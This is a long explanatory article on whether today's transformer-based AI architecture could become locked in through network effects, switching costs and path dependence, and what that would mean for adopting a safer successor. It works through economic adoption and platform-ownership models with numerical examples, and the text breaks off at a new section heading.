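# Lock-in of AI architectures through network effects and path dependence

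## What it would mean for an AI architecture to be locked in

An AI architecture is the basic design of an AI system: the type of network, the way developers train it, and the software that lets it act as an agent. Most of today's leading systems share one broad design. They are built around a transformer, a neural network that takes in a sequence of text fragments and weighs them against one another. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment in a very large body of text, then adjust it with feedback on its answers, and then connect it to tools such as a browser or a code editor.

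Lock-in occurs when people keep using an option because leaving it is costly or needs coordination, even if a better one exists. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s for technical standards, with the QWERTY keyboard as their favourite example. They treat lock-in as one possible result of path dependence, which Puffert's *Path Dependence* defines as the dependence of economic outcomes on earlier outcomes and not simply on current conditions.

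The worry is that early and heavy use of the present AI architecture could make it too costly to replace by the time a safer one is ready, meaning one that would cause less harm or be easier to check and correct. "AI lock-in" also has other meanings. *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues, uses it for human deskilling and dependence on AI. Writers on the long-term future use it for the permanent entrenchment of values, and *What is lock in* discusses technology only as an analogy. Either of these kinds of lock-in could happen even if AI architectures changed every year.

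### How the question reached AI research

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, applied the economists' idea of lock-in to deep learning, the family of methods that includes the transformer. In the first step of the process they describe, a powerful but flawed design gains momentum among researchers, investors and policymakers. The variety of ideas under study then shrinks, which creates a risk of lock-in. Finally, people regret the choice once its drawbacks are fully apparent. To study the first two steps, they used a statistical model to sort AI preprints into topics and measured how diverse the topics were. They found that diversity had stagnated in recent years, and that research involving private firms was less diverse and more influential than academic research. These findings don't establish lock-in, since a field may also concentrate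 on deep learning because it works best. The revised paper dates from January 2022, before chatbots came into general use.

On an online forum for alignment research, a participant asked for concrete examples of potential lock-in in AI research and could offer only two, both of which the participant considered weak. The first was that machine learning has settled on the programming language Python, although a stricter language such as OCaml would catch certain errors before a program runs. The participant thought it very unlikely that this would ever cause a catastrophe. The second concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward. Researchers might get used to patching together reward functions by hand, and textbooks and software libraries might be built around that practice, while a probably safer method, such as learning the reward from human judgements (reward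 modelling), stayed obscure. But the participant also expected researchers to adopt reward modelling quickly if DeepMind clearly showed it to be better. Developers later made reward models a standard part of tuning chatbots, which weakens the example. Maas, a researcher on AI governance, replied in November 2022 with the "hardware lottery", Sarah Hooker's term for the way available chips help decide which research ideas succeed, but added that it had not really been a permanent lock-in.

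Jedlička (2026) makes a broader claim in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that choices about architecture, data, interfaces, platforms and training will carry forward into later systems, leaving lasting traces he calls "foundational imprints". His evidence is largely historical, such as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute over the width of railway track. Such cases make the mechanism plausible, but they don't show how much it would cost to replace the transformer.

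### The chain of conditions

For the worry to come true, four things have to happen.

1. Present systems spread early, before a safer design is ready.
2. Their installed base (the users, tools and equipment already committed to them) raises the cost of leaving.
3. A safer successor arrives.
4. Users or developers fail to move to it, although the move would be worth its cost.

How locked in an AI architecture is depends on how much of the surrounding investment would lose its value if the architecture changed. Wide use alone does not show that an architecture would be hard to leave. A website may have a billion visitors, any of whom could go elsewhere tomorrow.

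Whether a successor will arrive is also uncertain, and depends partly on the earlier links of the chain. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers choose between improving a dominant technology and maintaining a second-rank alternative. They have strong incentives to work on the dominant one even where society would gain from diversity, because no single researcher captures the value of having a fallback. In a bad case, the safer design never gets built. That would be harder to detect than a finished successor with no customers, because there would be no unadopted design to point to.

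Buyers may also fail to switch architectures for reasons other than lock-in. If an AI system mostly harms people other than its buyer, the buyer may keep it even if switching costs nothing, just as a factory may keep polluting when a cleaner process is available. Economists call such harm an externality, and the usual remedies are liability, taxes and regulation. Lock-in is only the part of the reluctance to switch that would disappear if switching were free and everyone could agree on when to do it.

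### Five layers at which people could be stuck

The current AI architecture runs on chips, and people use it through tools and companies. They could become locked in to the architecture itself, the chips, the tools or the companies, and different parties would have to act to undo each kind of lock-in.

| Layer | Example | Who would have to move |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and their software | Graphics processors, with code libraries that run some network designs fast and others slowly | Chip makers, data-centre owners, AI developers |
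| Network architecture | The transformer | AI developers |
| Training method | Text prediction followed by reinforcement learning | AI developers |
| Agent tools and protocols | A common interface through which agents operate outside software | Toolmakers, AI developers, business users |
| Vendor | A model that a business can reach only through one company's interface and contract | The individual customer |

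The layers reinforce one another. Companies developed graphics processors for video games, and as Klinger and colleagues recount, these chips then made deep learning practical on a large scale. Its success drew investment, which paid for more data and computing infrastructure and so strengthened deep learning further. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) extends the account to software engineering, where models, agent frameworks, development environments, benchmarks and programmers' skills reinforce one another. The difficulty of replacing the transformer therefore depends heavily on how much else has to change with it. A developer can fairly easily adopt a new network that runs on the same chips and works with the same tools, but if the network also needs new chips, its proponents have to persuade several industries at once.

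Much of the economic writing on AI lock-in concerns lock-in to vendors, which harms customers and is remedied by a rival supplier. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), for example, describes how switching costs give the supplier of a large model power over customers who cannot easily leave. Firms are expected to invest in winning customers first and then extract profit from them. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) describes the general problem, which is that customers cannot respond when another supplier becomes more efficient.

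Switching to a rival supplier does not reduce architecture lock-in if the rival sells the same kind of system. A bank that moves from one leading AI company to another will probably replace one large transformer with another that was trained in a broadly similar way. A company can also put a new kind of network behind its existing interface, which changes the architecture its customers use without any effort on their part, even if they could never afford to change companies. Figures on how readily businesses switch vendors are therefore weak evidence about whether the industry could switch architectures. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) claims that rapid progress in language models prevents any stable dominance. The same caution applies to this claim, because the lead may pass from firm to firm every few months while all of them build on one design.

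### What makes leaving costly

*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer 2005) defines a direct network effect as a rise in each user's payoff from a good, and in the incentive to adopt it, as more people adopt it. Telephones are the textbook case. In AI, a protocol that lets one company's purchasing agent bargain with another company's sales agent becomes more valuable to each company as others adopt it. An indirect network effect works through a related market. For example, more owners of a computer attract more software, which benefits every owner. Similarly, a programmer who builds on transformers today finds ready-made libraries and experienced colleagues because so many others build on them too.

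Switching costs arise when a buyer has made an investment specific to its current seller and must repeat it for a new one. A hospital that has spent six months testing a model on its own records would have to test the replacement too. Each user faces this cost separately, and the hospital would face it even if it were the only customer.

On the supply side, economies of scale arise when the first copy of a product is expensive and later copies are cheap. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, cite an estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and would pass a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued. An established developer can spread that cost over its existing customers, whereas the backers of a new architecture must raise the money first. Learning by doing means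 a product gets cheaper or better as its makers gain experience. Engineers have spent years learning how to keep very large transformer training runs from failing, and those working on a different architecture would start without much of that knowledge.

Different causes of lock-in need different remedies. Klemperer recommends that policymakers cautiously favour compatibility between competing products. Compatible interfaces would weaken network effects and lower switching costs, but people would still have to acquire the experience that nobody yet has.

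Owners keep obsolete machines running because they have already paid for them, but as Puffert points out, this lasts only as long as the machines do. No railway equipment from the early nineteenth century is still in service, yet more than half of the world's routes still have the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches that George Stephenson carried over from coal tramways. The gauge persists because track and wheels wear out at different times, so each replacement has to fit what is already there, and because connecting railways gain from a common gauge. AI chips age much faster than rails. The money already spent on today's data centres could therefore delay a successor to the transformer by some years, but a longer lock-in would need something like the fit between wheel and track, with new chips designed around transformers and new transformers designed around those chips.

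### Which kind of path dependence the worry needs

Nearly every lasting decision limits later ones, so path dependence is common and often harmless. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) divides path dependence into three degrees to separate harmless cases from market failures. Suppose society takes an action a₀ at time t₀ that affects its later choices, and let V(a) be the discounted value of all net benefits to society of an action a.

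- First-degree path dependence is simply the lasting effect of a₀, with no implication that anything was lost. The field might have settled on the transformer by accident when a rival was equally safe and useful.
- In second-degree path dependence some alternative a₁ turns out to have been better, so that V(a₁) > V(a₀), but nobody knew this at t₀. After a decade of heavy use, researchers might discover that a neglected design would have been far easier to inspect.
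- In third-degree path dependence the superiority of a₁ is known, or someone could have found it out, and a feasible way of getting there exists or existed, yet society takes a₀ or stays with it. Developers might all agree that a safer architecture justifies the cost of moving, while each waits for the others to go first.

The worry about AI is justified only if there is third-degree path dependence, in the form where the error was avoidable and can still be remedied at a net gain after counting the cost of organising the move. If switching would cost more than it would bring, staying put is the right decision, however much people regret how they got there. Liebowitz and Margolis borrow the word "remediable" for this test from the economist Oliver Williamson. They place the burden of proof on whoever alleges the failure, who has to name a feasible alternative and not just an imaginable better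 world.

They consider such cases rare because people who know of a better path and would gain from it will pay to reach it, and the owner of a superior technology can subsidise early users and recover the money later. Their chief example is the home video recorder, where an early lead in users was not decisive. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but the rival VHS format offered longer playing times and by mid-1979 was outselling it by more than two to one.

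Puffert replies that the interesting cases mostly involve imperfect foresight, so the people concerned had no remedy available. He cites Paul David's point that lock-in can happen before anyone knows how good the different paths will prove. Liebowitz and Margolis class this as second-degree path dependence, which they don't consider a market failure. Klemperer objects that in the nineteenth century there was clearly some chance a better keyboard would come along, but it is hard to see what could have persuaded typists to wait for it, so the market never properly tested whether waiting was worthwhile. His point applies almost unchanged to AI, because we can ask whether keeping the choice of architecture open is worth some delay without knowing today which one will prove safer.

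Video recorders are also an easier case for the market than AI safety, because VHS buyers benefited from the longer tapes themselves and paid for them. Much of the benefit of a safer AI architecture would go to people who buy nothing from its developer. Some of them may not yet be born, a possibility that Liebowitz and Margolis allow for path dependence in general. A technology's owner can afford to subsidise users' switching costs only if somebody will later pay for the improvement.

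## Models of adoption: why early users commit too soon

A market can settle on the worse of two technologies even if every buyer chooses sensibly. Arthur (1983) gave the standard demonstration in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and the final version appeared as an article in 1989. He starts with an island where cars have just arrived and there is no rule about which side of the road to use. At first, people drive on both sides. Once a large enough share of drivers happen to use one side, the rest join them, whether or not it is the better side.

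### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers enter the market one at a time, when their old machine wears out, and keep what they buy for good. Type R buyers naturally prefer A, type S buyers naturally prefer B, and the next buyer is equally likely to be either type. Both technologies improve through learning by doing, so a buyer's payoff rises with the number of people who have already adopted the same technology (n_A or n_B).

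| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R (a_R > b_R) | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| Type S (b_S > a_S) | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

While the numbers of adopters are close, each type buys its favourite, and A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each purchase. An S-buyer switches to A once a_S + s·n_A is greater than b_S + s·n_B, that is, once A's lead exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s. From then on both types buy A, and its lead grows with every purchase. If B instead gets ahead by more than (a_R − b_R)/r, every later buyer takes B. A's lead follows a random walk between these two barriers, so it will eventually hit one of them. An observer who knew all the payoffs, but not the order in which buyers arrive, could predict that one technology would take the market but not which one.

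Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010), in *Competing Technologies*, simulated the model. Each type of adopter got 0.8 from its favourite technology and 0.2 from the other, plus 0.01 for every earlier adopter of the technology it chose, so once one technology led by more than 60 adopters, both types chose it. Ten simulations of 10,000 adopters each produced the lock-in that the theory predicts, though not always before the run ended. When they halved the network effect, lock-in often did not appear within 10,000 adopters, because the critical lead doubled to 120. A lead that changes by coin toss takes on average four times as long to grow twice as large (about 14,400 adopters instead of 3,600).

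The worse technology can win even without luck. Suppose all buyers are alike. A is worth 10 to its first adopter, rising by 1 with each later adopter, while B is worth 8 to its first adopter, rising by 2 with each later one. (The figures are illustrative, but Arthur describes this kind of case.) The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next, so every later buyer chooses it too. If everyone had chosen B instead, it would have been worth more than A from the fourth buyer onwards. A neglected AI design could be in the same position if it would have improved faster than the transformer given the same attention. Nobody could tell this from the two designs as they stand.

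Arthur concludes that a small tax or subsidy has no effect after lock-in, because the leading technology's advantage grows with each purchase, and that a subsidy large enough to work moves the whole market to the other technology.

Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar also tested whether a breakthrough could rescue a technology that had lost. They waited until A had two-thirds of a market of more than 2,000 adopters, then multiplied both adopter types' natural preference for B by ten and divided their preference for A by ten. The lock-in never broke until they changed the figures by a further factor of ten. This result depends on the assumption that each new adopter adds the same benefit, the ten-thousandth as much as the tenth, so it may be less discouraging than it looks for someone who hopes to launch a safer AI architecture late. Arthur notes that if learning runs out and the payoffs level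 off, the two technologies can share the market.

Lock-in in the model also requires buyers to notice very small leads. A lead of 60 is only 0.6% of a market of 10,000. When Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar assumed that buyers overlook any difference smaller than 5% of the market and then follow their own taste, lock-in disappeared in nine runs out of ten. It also tended to disappear when buyers gave up their favourite only for a gain of at least 5%. Competition usually returned when S-buyers stopped benefiting from other people's adoption. They therefore recommend countering the network effects, rather than seeking further breakthroughs, once a market is locked in. For AI, this would mean making a successor work with existing tools before improving it further.

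Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, reworks Arthur's payoff for people who hand their work over to AI. If n_A people delegate, each of them gets

U = P(n_A)/C + r·n_A,

where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort of getting them, and r·n_A is the benefit of doing what everyone else does. Hila assumes that quality falls once delegation becomes very common, because errors spread unnoticed and people lose the skill to catch them. A user who goes back to careful checking gives up the low effort and the benefit of conformity, and cannot restore the general quality alone. People may therefore go on delegating even though all of them would be better off if everybody checked more. Hila offers no data, and the conclusion depends on the assumed fall in quality. This is lock-in to a habit and not to an architecture.

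### Inertia and momentum

In Arthur's model, buyers must choose when their turn comes, and their payoffs depend on the choices of earlier buyers but not later ones. Real buyers also have to guess what later buyers will do. A firm considering rebuilding its software agents around a new architecture, for example, will want to know whether its suppliers and toolmakers will follow.

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied markets where an old technology already has many users and people can move to a new one only gradually. The first to move suffer disproportionately from temporary incompatibility. Each user would therefore rather wait, and the market may stay with the old technology even when everyone would gain from switching together. Economists call this excess inertia. There can also be excess momentum, where the market moves to the new technology although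 keeping the old one would have been better overall. This can happen because new users who choose the new technology leave existing users stranded on a network that has stopped growing, and have no reason to consider that loss. We therefore can't predict from network effects alone whether users will leave an AI architecture too late or too early.

Farrell and Saloner's earlier model, from 1985, deals with users who don't know how keen the others are on a new technology. Kretschmer (2007) explains in *Splintering and Inertia in Network Industries* that the keenest users move first and the moderately keen follow once they see somebody move. This bandwagon largely solves the problem of getting users to leave the old technology. But it needs at least one user who values the new technology enough to risk being the only one to adopt it, and a safer AI system that is no more useful than the old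 one may not have such a user.

### The choice between adopting now and waiting

Choi and Thum (1997), in *Market Structure and the Timing of Technology Adoption with Network Externalities*, build their model around the option of waiting, which Arthur deliberately left out. The model has two periods and two equally large groups of users, and no user buys twice. The early group arrives in period 1, when only the old technology A exists, and can adopt A or wait for the new technology B, which arrives in period 2. The later group arrives in period 2 and chooses between A and B.

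Technology A is worth a per period to each group, and technology B is worth b in period 2, with b > a. If both groups end up with the same technology, each also gets a network benefit n in period 2. Many competing firms supply each technology, so prices fall to the cost of production, which Choi and Thum set at zero.

| Outcome | Early group gets | Later group gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take A | 2a + n | a + n | 3a + 2n |
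| Early group takes A, later group takes B | 2a | b | 2a + b |
| Early group waits, both take B | b + n | b + n | 2b + 2n |

Waiting is better for society than having both groups on A if 2b > 3a, that is, if B's advantage, b − a, exceeds a/2. Waiting is better for society than a split market if b + 2n > 2a.

The early group first predicts what the later group will do. If the early group has adopted A, the later group will follow as long as a + n > b, meaning that the network benefit n exceeds B's advantage, b − a. In that case the early group gets 2a + n from adopting A and b + n from waiting, so it waits only if b − a exceeds a. B's advantage therefore has to be twice as large to persuade the early group to wait as it does for waiting to benefit society, because the early group alone goes a period without A but receives only half of the benefit of waiting.

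If instead B's advantage exceeds n, the later group will choose B whatever the early group does. The early group then waits if b + n > 2a, but waiting is better for society if b + 2n > 2a. The early group's condition omits one n, the network benefit that the later group gets if the early group waits.

An example with illustrative figures, which are not from Choi and Thum, shows the conflict. Suppose A is worth 10 a period to each group, B is worth 18, and each group gains another 15 if both use the same technology. If both groups take A, the total is 60. If the early group waits and both take B, the total is 66. But the early group gets 35 by adopting A (two periods at 10, plus 15) and only 33 by waiting, so it adopts A. The later group follows, because it gets 25 from A and would get only 18 from using B alone. It would have got 33 if the early group had waited, so the early group's decision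 gains 2 for itself and loses 8 for the later group. Choi and Thum call this excess early adoption "insufficient waiting".

Both groups would gain if the later group paid the early one any amount between 2 and 8 to wait. Liebowitz and Margolis expect people who would gain from a better path to find such bargains, but in this model they can't, because the later group has not yet arrived when the early group has to decide. A company that owned B might pay the early group instead, but owning B would also let it raise the price later.

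Users don't always adopt too soon. If B's value rises to 22 and everything else stays the same, the early group gets 37 by waiting and 35 by adopting, so it waits, and the total is 74. This requires no regulator or agreement between the groups.

### Safety that the buyer does not enjoy

In Choi and Thum's model, users receive all the benefits of the technology they choose. For AI, it makes sense to extend the example to people outside the market. Suppose that, for each group that uses B, 5 of B's advantage of 12 is safety that third parties enjoy. B is then worth only 17 to its users, and its private advantage falls from 12 to 7. The early group gets 32 by waiting and 35 by adopting A, so it adopts A, and the later group follows. Society as a whole gets 60 instead of 74. Compared with waiting, the early group gains 3, the later group loses 7 and the third parties lose 10.

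In this example, the two groups of users could still avoid the damage by agreeing to wait. Even if they cared nothing for third parties, together they would get 64 from waiting (17 + 15 for each group) and 60 from A. But if 8 of the 12 were safety for others, B would be worth 14 to its users, and they would get only 58 from waiting. Even perfect coordination among users would then leave them on A, although the total including third parties would still be 74 with B. Contracts or industry agreements between early and later users could solve the first problem but not the second, which is an ordinary externality like the factory's pollution.

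A successor whose only advantage is safety for other people is even less likely to be adopted. Its private advantage to the adopter is zero, or negative if the safety makes it slower or more expensive. A developer who wants people to adopt a safer design therefore has a strong reason to make it more useful as well.

### How large the advantage must be

In Choi and Thum's competitive case, later users choose B whatever earlier users have done if technical progress, b − a, exceeds the network benefit, n. Suppose, for example, that A is worth 10, B is worth 17 and the network benefit is 2. The early group still adopts too soon, because it gets 20 from A and would get 19 by waiting. But the later group takes B, which gives it 17 instead of the 12 it would get on A, so only the early group is stuck with the older technology. The two groups get a total of 37, compared with 38 if the early group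 had waited.

Excess momentum appears here too. Suppose A is worth 20, the network benefit is 5 and B is worth 27. The early group adopts A, as it should. The later group would get 27 from B or 25 from A, so it chooses B and gains 2, but the early group loses the network benefit of 5. Society would have been better off if both groups had adopted A.

The whole market gets stuck on A harmfully only if B's advantage meets three conditions. It must be more than a/2, or waiting wouldn't have been worthwhile. It must be less than a, or the early group would have waited. It must also be less than n, or the later group would have moved. If A is worth 10 and the network benefit is 15, B must be worth between 15 and 20. Benefits to third parties widen this range. If 5 of B's value is safety for others, the range for B's full value becomes 15 to 25.

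The length of the wait also matters. Choi and Thum assume the two periods are equally valuable, which suits a technology that takes a long time to arrive. Suppose instead that people wait one year for B and then use it for five. If A is worth 10 over those five years, people lose only 2 by going without it for a year. The early group will now wait if B is worth more than 12, and society gains from waiting if B is worth more than 11. Early commitment would therefore be a much smaller problem for a safer AI architecture known to be a year away than for one a decade away.

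Growth in the number of users increases the possible harm from early adoption but reduces early users' influence on later ones. If the later group is nine times as large as the early one, B's advantage per group-sized block of users needs to be only 1, rather than 5, for society to gain from waiting, while the early group still needs an advantage of 10 before it will wait. But as Choi and Thum point out, a larger group attaches less value to sharing a technology with a smaller one. Nine new users have little reason to put up with an inferior system for the sake of one old user. If most of the people who will ever use AI have yet to start, today's users have less power to determine everyone else's choice than their present number might suggest.

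### What changes if the assumptions do

The model's result depends heavily on its ban on repeat purchases, which Choi and Thum defend for durable goods with high switching costs. Suppose that, in the example where B is worth 18, the early group can buy A now and move to B later at a switching cost k. If both groups then take B, the early group gets 10 in the first period and 33 − k in the second. That beats the 35 from staying on A whenever k is below 8, and the two groups' total of 76 − k is then also higher than the 66 from waiting. Low switching costs therefore make early adoption harmless, or even desirable, because people can use A in the meantime. Both groups might still stay on A, since neither would want to choose B without a signal that the other will too. If k lies between 8 and 16, society gains from the move, but the early group won't make it without compensation. How much it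 costs AI customers to buy again is an empirical question.

The case for lock-in is also weaker if the technologies are compatible. If A and B worked perfectly together, everybody would get the network benefit of 15 whichever technology they used. The early group would take A and get 35, the later group would take B and get 33, and the total of 68 would be higher than the 66 from waiting. Companies sometimes have a reason to make their products compatible. Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009) find in their model that firms with installed bases of similar size do so as long as network effects are not too strong. If one firm pulls ahead and ends compatibility, the smaller one cuts its prices to catch up and restore compatibility.

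Uncertainty about when B will arrive has the opposite effect, and nobody knows when a safer AI architecture will come. Take the case with B worth 22, in which the early group waited voluntarily. Now suppose that B arrives in period 2 only with some probability, and that if it doesn't, both groups take A then and get 25 each. The early group will wait only if it thinks the chance of arrival is above 83%, but waiting is worthwhile for society above 42%. Between those figures, users reasonably refuse to wait, although society would gain on average if they did. Uncertainty about how good or dangerous A and B will turn out to be raises a separate problem about the value of learning before an irreversible choice.

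Choi and Thum also assume that each group acts as one person and picks the outcome its members like best. Relaxing this assumption could make early adoption more or less likely. If B is worth 22, an early user who expects the rest to adopt A does best to adopt it too, because that gives a payoff of 35, while waiting alone would give at most 25. So the early users may all adopt A although they would all prefer that the whole group wait. But if B is worth 18, a user who expects the others to wait for B will wait as well, because adopting A alone gives only 20. The early group might then wait when it would have preferred to adopt, and society would be better off. Expectations about AI progress could matter a good deal in such a market, even if they were wrong.

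### When fear of being stranded makes users hold back

The early users in Choi and Thum's model know how the later group will respond. Kretschmer objects that models with a fixed order of adoption miss an important reason for early users to hold back, which is that they may not know what later ones will want. His own model has two potential adopters and two new, incompatible technologies. Each potential adopter can adopt early, late or never, and the choice is irreversible. Each is either an enthusiast, who might adopt first, a follower, who adopts only after the other has, or an intransigent, who never adopts. Neither knows which type the other is. The network benefit alone does not cover the cost of adoption.

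With a single new technology, enthusiasts in the bandwagon outcome always adopt immediately. With two, an enthusiast risks choosing one just as the other adopter chooses its rival, and then neither would get the network benefit. Kretschmer calls this splintering. Splintering affects flexible users most, because they would be content with either technology and can gain by waiting to see which one the other adopter picks.

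If the two technologies are equally good, he finds that each enthusiast adopts early with probability 1/2 + q/p, as long as this is less than 1. Here p is the probability that an adopter is an enthusiast and q the probability that an adopter is a follower. For example, if 40% of adopters are enthusiasts and 10% are followers, an enthusiast adopts early three times out of four and otherwise waits. Followers make early adoption more attractive because they need somebody to lead them, while other enthusiasts make it less attractive because they may lead toward the other technology.

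A second technology can even destroy the market for the first if it makes the enthusiasts too cautious to adopt either. Kretschmer mentions quadraphonic sound, a four-loudspeaker recording system that companies sold in two incompatible versions. Many buyers chose neither because they feared ending up with the unsuccessful one. But a second technology also adds variety, so if the enthusiasts value the new technologies highly enough, adoption becomes more likely and average welfare may rise.

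In AI, the effect of this caution depends on whether people are cautious about adopting today's systems or about replacing them. A business that still works without AI may put off buying today's systems because it expects them to become obsolete, and then fewer users commit too soon. A business that already depends on today's systems may have the same fear about their replacements. If it is offered three incompatible safer designs, it may keep the old architecture until one of them has a clear lead.

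## Models of platform ownership: when one firm controls the old or the new technology

In the models so far, many firms sell each technology at cost, so none of them can profit from making it the standard. Economists call a technology sponsored if one firm controls its supply and price, and that control gives the firm a reason to invest in promoting it. The basic transformer design is closer to an unsponsored technology, because many companies build their own versions, but a single company could own a successor.

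### How an owner can buy the early market

Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, studied two incompatible technologies that compete for an early group of buyers and then a later one. A firm that owns one of the technologies can sell to the early group at a loss and recover the loss from the later group, who will pay extra to join an established network. Suppliers of a technology that no firm owns can't do this, because competition among them would keep the later price down to cost.

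Suppose technology A costs 5 to supply to an early buyer and 8 to a later one, while technology B costs 9 early and 5 later. The two technologies work equally well, and each buyer gains 10 if both choose the same one. Supplying both buyers with A costs 13 in total and supplying both with B costs 14, so A is slightly better for society.

- If nobody owns either technology, the early buyer takes A for 5. The later buyer follows, because the network benefit of 10 outweighs the 3 saved by buying B.
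- If one firm owns B, it can sell B to the early buyer for just under 5, at a loss of about 4. The later buyer would have to give up the network benefit to buy A for 8, so B's owner can charge up to 18 and make 13. B takes the market although it costs more overall.
- If both technologies have owners, B's owner can afford to pay the early buyer as much as 4 to take B. A's owner would make only 7 from the later buyer, so it can pay the early buyer no more than 2, and B wins again.

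Katz and Shapiro found that when neither technology has an owner, the one that is better today tends to win. If only one has an owner, that one may win even if it is inferior. If both have owners, the one that will be better in the future has the advantage. Farrell and Klemperer explain that a lower future cost counts twice in this last case, because it raises its owner's later profit and reduces the rival's. This is encouraging for a safer AI architecture that starts out expensive but would improve with use, because its owner could cover early losses with later profits.

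But the owner has to predict those profits correctly and borrow against them. It may also be unable to set a price below zero, since people would take the payment and never use the product. Farrell and Klemperer therefore think that future advantages usually have too little influence on early prices. *An Experimental Market with Network Effects and One Sponsored Seller* (2003) tested the one-owner model in a laboratory. Buyers behaved much as predicted, but the evidence for the theory as a whole was mixed.

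An owner can also reassure buyers who fear being the only ones to switch. Farrell and Klemperer describe a contract that sets a normal price if everybody joins and a very low one if few do, so each buyer gains by signing, whatever the others decide. Such contracts are rare, perhaps because buyers doubt that a new firm could afford to honour them if its product failed. Charging by use has a similar effect, and AI developers already charge many business customers this way.

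Expectations can also protect an established owner. If buyers believe that it will win whatever happens, it can keep the market without matching a rival's offer. The rival then gains only from an improvement so large that buyers would switch even if they expected nobody else to. A modest improvement in safety would probably not be enough.

### Why users may not wait for an owned successor

Choi and Thum find that ownership can hurt the new technology instead. In the earlier example, A is worth 10 a period, B is worth 22 and the network benefit is 15. If many firms supply B, the early group waits, because waiting for B is worth 37 and adopting A is worth 35.

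Now suppose one firm owns B, while many still supply A. If the early group waits, nobody has A when B arrives, and both groups can choose either technology. The owner can then charge 12 for B, which is its whole advantage over A, so a user who waited gets 22 + 15 − 12 = 25. The early group can foresee this and takes A, which gives it 35. The later group follows, because it gets 25 from A and would get only 22 from B even if B were free. The owner of B earns nothing, although it would have earned 24 if the early group had waited.

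Making B somewhat better does not persuade the early group to wait. If B were worth 24, its owner would charge 14, and users who waited would still get 25. The early group waits only if B is worth more than 25. Above that value, the later group would choose B even if the early group had chosen A, so early users of A would lose the network benefit and get only 20. With competing suppliers, B needed to be worth only 20 for the early group to wait. If the network benefit is smaller than the value of using A for one period, early users never wait for an owned successor, no matter how good it is.

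Choi and Thum note that when B is expensive to develop, the lost sales may prevent it from appearing at all. Similarly, an AI developer may never build a safer design if it expects users to be committed to transformers by the time the design is ready.

### Licensing as a promise about future prices

The owner of B would do better if it could promise early users a low price. Choi and Thum suggest that it license the technology to other firms in advance, at a fixed royalty per unit. Competition among these firms then holds the price down to the royalty. Choi and Thum mention the DVD as an example of early licensing, since nine companies agreed on technical specifications and licence terms before it reached the market.

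In the example, the early group gets 37 minus the royalty if it waits, so it will do so as long as the royalty is below 2. The owner earns just under 4 from the two groups instead of nothing, and total value rises from 60 to 74.

If A also has an owner, that owner can respond by subsidising early users. Once the early group has adopted A, the later group will pay up to 3 to join it, because A is worth 25 to them and a free B is worth 22. The owner can therefore pay early users up to 3 and recover the money later. A subsidy of 3 would give the early group 38, more than the 37 it would get by waiting for a free B.

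| Who supplies the technologies | Early group gets by waiting | Early group gets by adopting A | What both groups use | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many firms supply A and B | 37 | 35 | B | 74 |
| One firm owns B; many supply A | 25 | 35 | A | 60 |
| The owner of B licenses it in advance; many supply A | Just over 35 | 35 | B | 74 |
| The owner of B licenses it in advance; another firm owns A | At most 37 | Up to 38 | A | 60 |

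A wins only narrowly in the last row. If B were worth 23, later users would pay only 2 extra for A. A's owner could then offer early users a total of 37, while a free B would give them 38, so B would win.

The owner of A could also use licensing to commit to a future price. This makes no difference in the example above, but it does if A is worth 10, B is worth 17 and the network benefit is 5. The later group then prefers B even if the early group has A. Without a commitment from A's owner, B's owner licenses it for just under 2, both groups use B, and the total is 44. If A's owner instead commits in advance to paying later users slightly more than 2 to take A, early users know that others will join them and will pay almost 3 for it. The owner makes nearly 1 overall and keeps the market, but the total falls to 40. An informal promise would not work, because once the early group had paid, the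 owner would have no reason to subsidise the later one.

Both owners commit to a price, but with opposite effects. The owner of B commits to sharing the gains from waiting with early users. The owner of A commits to keeping later users who would otherwise leave, which makes early adoption more attractive. Choi and Thum decline to draw policy conclusions from this contrast because firms may have many other reasons to license.

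Sometimes the owner of B prefers not to license. If A is worth 10, B is worth 18 and the network benefit is 3, the royalty would have to be below 1 to persuade the early group to wait, which would bring in less than 2 in total. The owner can make 5 by leaving the early group on A and selling B only to the later group, so it does this even though the total value is then 38 instead of 42.

For an AI developer, a comparable promise might be to publish the successor's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), so that other companies could also run it. Such a promise works only if users want the successor enough to wait for it. In the earlier case where 5 of B's advantage of 12 is safety for other people, the early group would not wait even for a free B, so no royalty, however low, could persuade it to wait.

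### Why the two models disagree

Choi and Thum point to two differences between their model and Katz and Shapiro's. Early users can wait for a better technology in Choi and Thum's model, but not in Katz and Shapiro's. Katz and Shapiro also assume that both technologies are on sale from the start, so an owner can win over early buyers with a low price. In Choi and Thum's model, the new technology, B, doesn't exist in the first period, so its owner has nothing to sell at a discount while early users are deciding.

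The owner could still pay people to wait. In the example, it would have to give the early group slightly more than 10 to make up the difference between 25 and 35, and would then collect 24 from both groups. But it would need the money before it had any sales. It would also have to identify the people who would otherwise have adopted A, because others could ask for the payment too.

The better model for AI therefore depends on how developed the safer architecture is. If a developer can already sell a usable version, it can subsidise early customers, as in Katz and Shapiro's model. If the architecture is still a research project, Choi and Thum's result is more relevant. In the second row of the table, many firms can supply the established design, one firm owns its successor, and users don't wait.

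### When the dominant firm also makes the successor

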